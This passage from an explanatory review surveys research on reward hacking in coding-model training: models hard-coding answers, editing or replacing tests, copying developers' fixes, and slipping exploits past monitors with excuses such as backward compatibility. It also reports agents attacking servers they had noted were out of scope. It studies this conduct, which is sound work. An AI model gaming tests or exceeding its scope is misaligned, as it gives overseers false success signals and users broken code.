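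In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had the agent strengthen the tests for tasks where they were too loose, which succeeded for 4,909 of 5,351 tasks. They then trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The model trained with the stronger tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Each version had only one run, but the 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly 2-point difference between the team's repeated runs elsewhere, and the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint.

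The two teams' stronger tests checked different things. Zhang and colleagues required every new test to pass on the original code, so their tests could detect only damage to existing behavior. Most of the tests that Liu and colleagues added fail on the original code (84% in two of the collections and 51% in the third), so they check the requested change. One task was to make doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation, search folders. The original tests accepted a patch that looked only for two common file types and ignored the user's settings. The new tests require a patch to follow those settings. A model that learns to finish such fixes should do better on new tasks, even when a benchmark's ordinary tests are used to grade it.

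The Arctic-SWE experiment also gave stronger tests more opportunity to affect the results. It used only tasks whose tests the agent had found too loose, and it strengthened the tests for all of them, while the hardened SWE-Gym set had new tests for about a quarter of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out this difference. Training also lasted longer in the Arctic-SWE experiment, and the models differed in size.

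Another possible cause is that Liu and colleagues permanently retired a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. With the original tests, the model could lose a useful task after writing eight wrong patches. By step 250, the run with the original tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the run with the stronger tests. The stronger tests may therefore have helped partly by leaving the model more tasks to practice on, a benefit that would not carry over to a training run without this rule.

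The stronger Arctic-SWE tests were checked less strictly for fairness. Liu and colleagues instructed the agent not to test private details of the developers' fix, but the final check required only that the developers' fix pass and the original code fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that strengthened tests can reject valid alternatives, as SWE-ABS did on 53 tasks before its team corrected them. The Arctic-SWE results suggest that the added checks helped more than any new false negatives hurt, but the team did not count those false negatives.

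The two findings are compatible if tests for incomplete fixes help more than tests for broken features, or if hardening helps only when it covers most of a weak training set. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same loosely tested tasks, adding tests for incomplete fixes, tests for broken features, both or neither, with several seeds and no retirement rule. They would also need to check whether the patches that pass on new tasks are correct, because the benchmark score alone could miss a fall in the number of wrong patches that pass.

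## When do models exploit weak tests?

Most of the wrong programs that earned reward in Zhang's MBPP runs looked like genuine attempts to solve the task. Models can also engage in reward hacking, where they pursue the reward directly, for example by storing expected answers, changing the tests or finding someone else's solution. How often they do this depends on what they can see and what their instructions allow. Measured rates for leading models range from under 1% of tasks to 92%.

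### Telling a mistake from an exploit

Whether a model has exploited a test depends on how it arrived at its program, so the program alone may not reveal it. Suppose a model can see the test `assert second_largest([5]) is None`. If it adds a rule that any list of one number gives `None`, it has learned from the test how to treat a case that the task left open. If it adds a rule for the list `[5]` alone, it has probably just hard-coded the answer. The `is_leap` patch that makes an exception only for 1900 is harder to judge, because a model might write it to pass a test it had read or as a clumsy repair after reading only the bug report.

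In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted stored answers and altered tests as reward hacking, but put "heuristic" programs in a separate category. Such a program might search exhaustively when the input is small and return a fixed answer when it is large. It doesn't solve the problem, but it may be the best the model could do.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, gives a debatable example. An agent working on the date library Carbon saw that the tests required calendar arithmetic with the default conversion factors, so it wrote separate code for custom factors. The paper lists this as overfitting to visible tests, but a programmer could reasonably treat a project's tests as part of its specification.

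Reward hacking doesn't always involve a false positive, because an exploit can produce correct code. When an agent copies the developers' fix from the internet, as one leading model did on SWE-bench Pro, the patch is correct, so a stronger test wouldn't reject it. Rewarding the patch still trains the model to look for the answer instead of debugging.

### Tests that contradict the task

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created tasks that no program could pass legitimately, so they did not have to judge intentions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require `second_largest([3, 1, 2])` to return 3 instead of 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one requires a different result for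 the same input. The researchers confirmed that the developers' fix and an empty patch both failed on the 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They could not run this check on the 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench because they had no reference solutions for them.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to write code to get around it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder exploited the conflicting repository tasks, they mostly changed the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special cases for the tested inputs.

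Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Exploit rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Contest | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Repository | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repository | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | Repository | 54% | 9% |
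| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | Repository | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | Repository | 33% | 38% |

One of the looser sets of instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so a model that passed may have been choosing between conflicting orders. But another set didn't mention passing the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still exploited them on more than 85% of the contest problems. In the main experiment, the models had to keep working after a failed submission, whereas the option to stop ended the run at once. This option greatly reduced exploitation by GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that they often exploited the tests because they had no other way to finish. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

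Hiding the tests reduced the exploit rate on repository tasks to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from models making their programs more general in case of unexpected tests. The high rates therefore apply to agents that can see the tests that grade them, which is unusual in training. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from changing them, but other exploits remained possible.

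Exploitation is much rarer when an honest solution can pass the tests. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with visible tests that the agents could edit. On the 145 problems with fair tests, they confirmed one case of hard-coded answers or altered tests for OpenAI's Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. Claude Code also wrote heuristic programs for about a fifth of these problems. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

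Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast fits the results from ImpossibleBench. It also connects the two kinds of test error. If the model can see a test that rejects every honest solution, only exploits earn reward on that task, and GRPO reinforces them. Fixing false negatives may therefore also reduce reward hacking.

### Shortcuts in agent training

The Qwen team studied exploitation on the tasks used to train its own agents. It had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. An automated review then labeled behaviors in recorded attempts by a Qwen-Turbo model, 60.0% of which passed the tests:

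| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Considers how the grader works when choosing a patch | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Alters the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looks up information about the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieves a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
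| Changes tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviors that involve finding the fix or information about it elsewhere were associated with a higher pass rate. The team concludes that its precautions reduced the benefit of the other behaviors. This is plausible, but the team gives no comparable figures for environments without the precautions. An agent may also change tests because it is already stuck, which would produce a low pass rate whether or not the precautions worked. No behavior's correlation with success was stronger than about 0.11.

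Some labels also cover fairly innocent actions. The team illustrates the label for changed tests with an agent that added a test file to reproduce a Django bug.

The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files. Attempts that matched a list of shortcut patterns received a penalty. After each stretch of training, a separate agent reviewed recent attempts and added recurring new shortcuts to the list. The table gives average results on three SWE-bench benchmarks, and its last row is the sum of the other two rows.

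| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was almost 8 points lower with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without it. That model's pass rate could stay high while the share of passes without shortcuts dropped sharply late in training.

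In its introduction, the Qwen team credits the improvement to both the monitor and the filtering of faulty training tasks. But the paper compares results with and without the monitor, which doesn't measure what the filtering contributed.

The 20-point rise in passes without shortcuts doesn't mean that the model learned to solve another 20% of the tasks, because every flagged pass counts as a failure and the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The same monitor supplied the training penalty and flagged the passes, so any shortcut it missed would count as a pass without shortcuts.

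In a separate test by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models monitored agents by reading records of their attempts. They caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on impossible contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop Django from using outdated option names. It instead wrote code that preferred an outdated name, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

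### Effects beyond the training tasks

A model that learns to exploit tests on one set of tasks may do so on others. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 paper, tracked three models trained on an artificial coding task, first by imitating synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning. The rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a different set of problems, rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning.

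*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found a similar effect with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's exploit rate on ImpossibleBench's contest problems rose from 3% to 38% after it was trained in coding environments that rewarded exploits. The researchers also tested versions that had first learned a set of written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to exploit tests, even when part of the reward was for following the rules, but they continued to hack less than gpt-oss-20b on short text tasks that didn't resemble the training environments.

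In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether the effects of reward hacking extend beyond coding. They followed models from pretraining through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments. Models that learned to exploit these tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never directly rewarded the wider misbehavior.

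The result is more relevant to practice because it comes from real training environments, but it is unclear how far it applies elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found the effect only in part. A reader commenting on Golechha and colleagues' post noted that misalignment rates were low on every evaluation except one.

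The two teams also seem to disagree about inoculation prompting, a possible remedy. The instructions during training permit or even request the exploit, so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with breaking rules. Anthropic reported favorable results, but in the institute's experiments, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misalignment. The same reader pointed out this apparent conflict but noted the wide margins of error, so it may be due to chance. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Jose and Stastny, who found that training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

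Ordinary false positives may not cause this wider misbehavior. Zhang argues that it arises because the model's actions count as cheating, while a wrong program that looks like an honest attempt does not. Zhang didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a test suite that misses an edge case mainly teaches the model to write worse code, and the broader danger comes from rewarding actions that the model can recognize as cheating.

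Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding such actions could have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. This is speculative because the experiments did not examine how those agents were trained.

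### Can a fixed reward keep working?

The Qwen team claims that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep updating the verifier. Honest solutions dropped late in the team's unmonitored run, which supports this claim, as does its report that new shortcuts appeared during training. Rajan's attacks on repository tests are also consistent with it, because the stronger attacker found wrong patches for many more tasks against the same tests.

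The Qwen team compared a monitor that it kept updating with no monitor at all. To show that the updates were necessary, it would also have needed a run with a fixed monitor. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. The theorem rules out a perfect verifier for all programs, but it doesn't imply that a particular verifier gets worse as models get better.

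Stronger models may be more able to exploit tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are more inclined to do so. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher exploit rates, although the newer Claude models exploited tests less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models might still exploit tests on tasks harder than those in their fixed benchmark.

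*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features separately, and the hidden tests check them in combination. All the leading agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap was larger for smaller models. According to Zhang, the gap also grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size.

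A model that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together would show the same gap that Zhao and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues found several honest attempts that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The smaller gaps of stronger models may therefore reflect better programming, and they neither confirm nor refute the Qwen team's claim.

Zhang's training runs can't settle the question either. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 to 800 steps, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to discover exploits. The opportunity to exploit the tests probably matters too. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 paper on training with LeetCode problems, describes models that could replace the tests used to grade them. In the first 10 steps they often tried this but usually failed, and from about step 10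 to step 25 they returned to solving the problems. Successful exploits dominated the rest of training.

The exploits in that experiment seemed to be gone at step 20 but returned long before step 400, so the length of Zhang's runs can't be the only reason that exploitation didn't grow there. Even a lasting decline can be misleading. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which the exploit rate fell to 3% when training used a correct reward, but the models kept the underlying ability to exploit.
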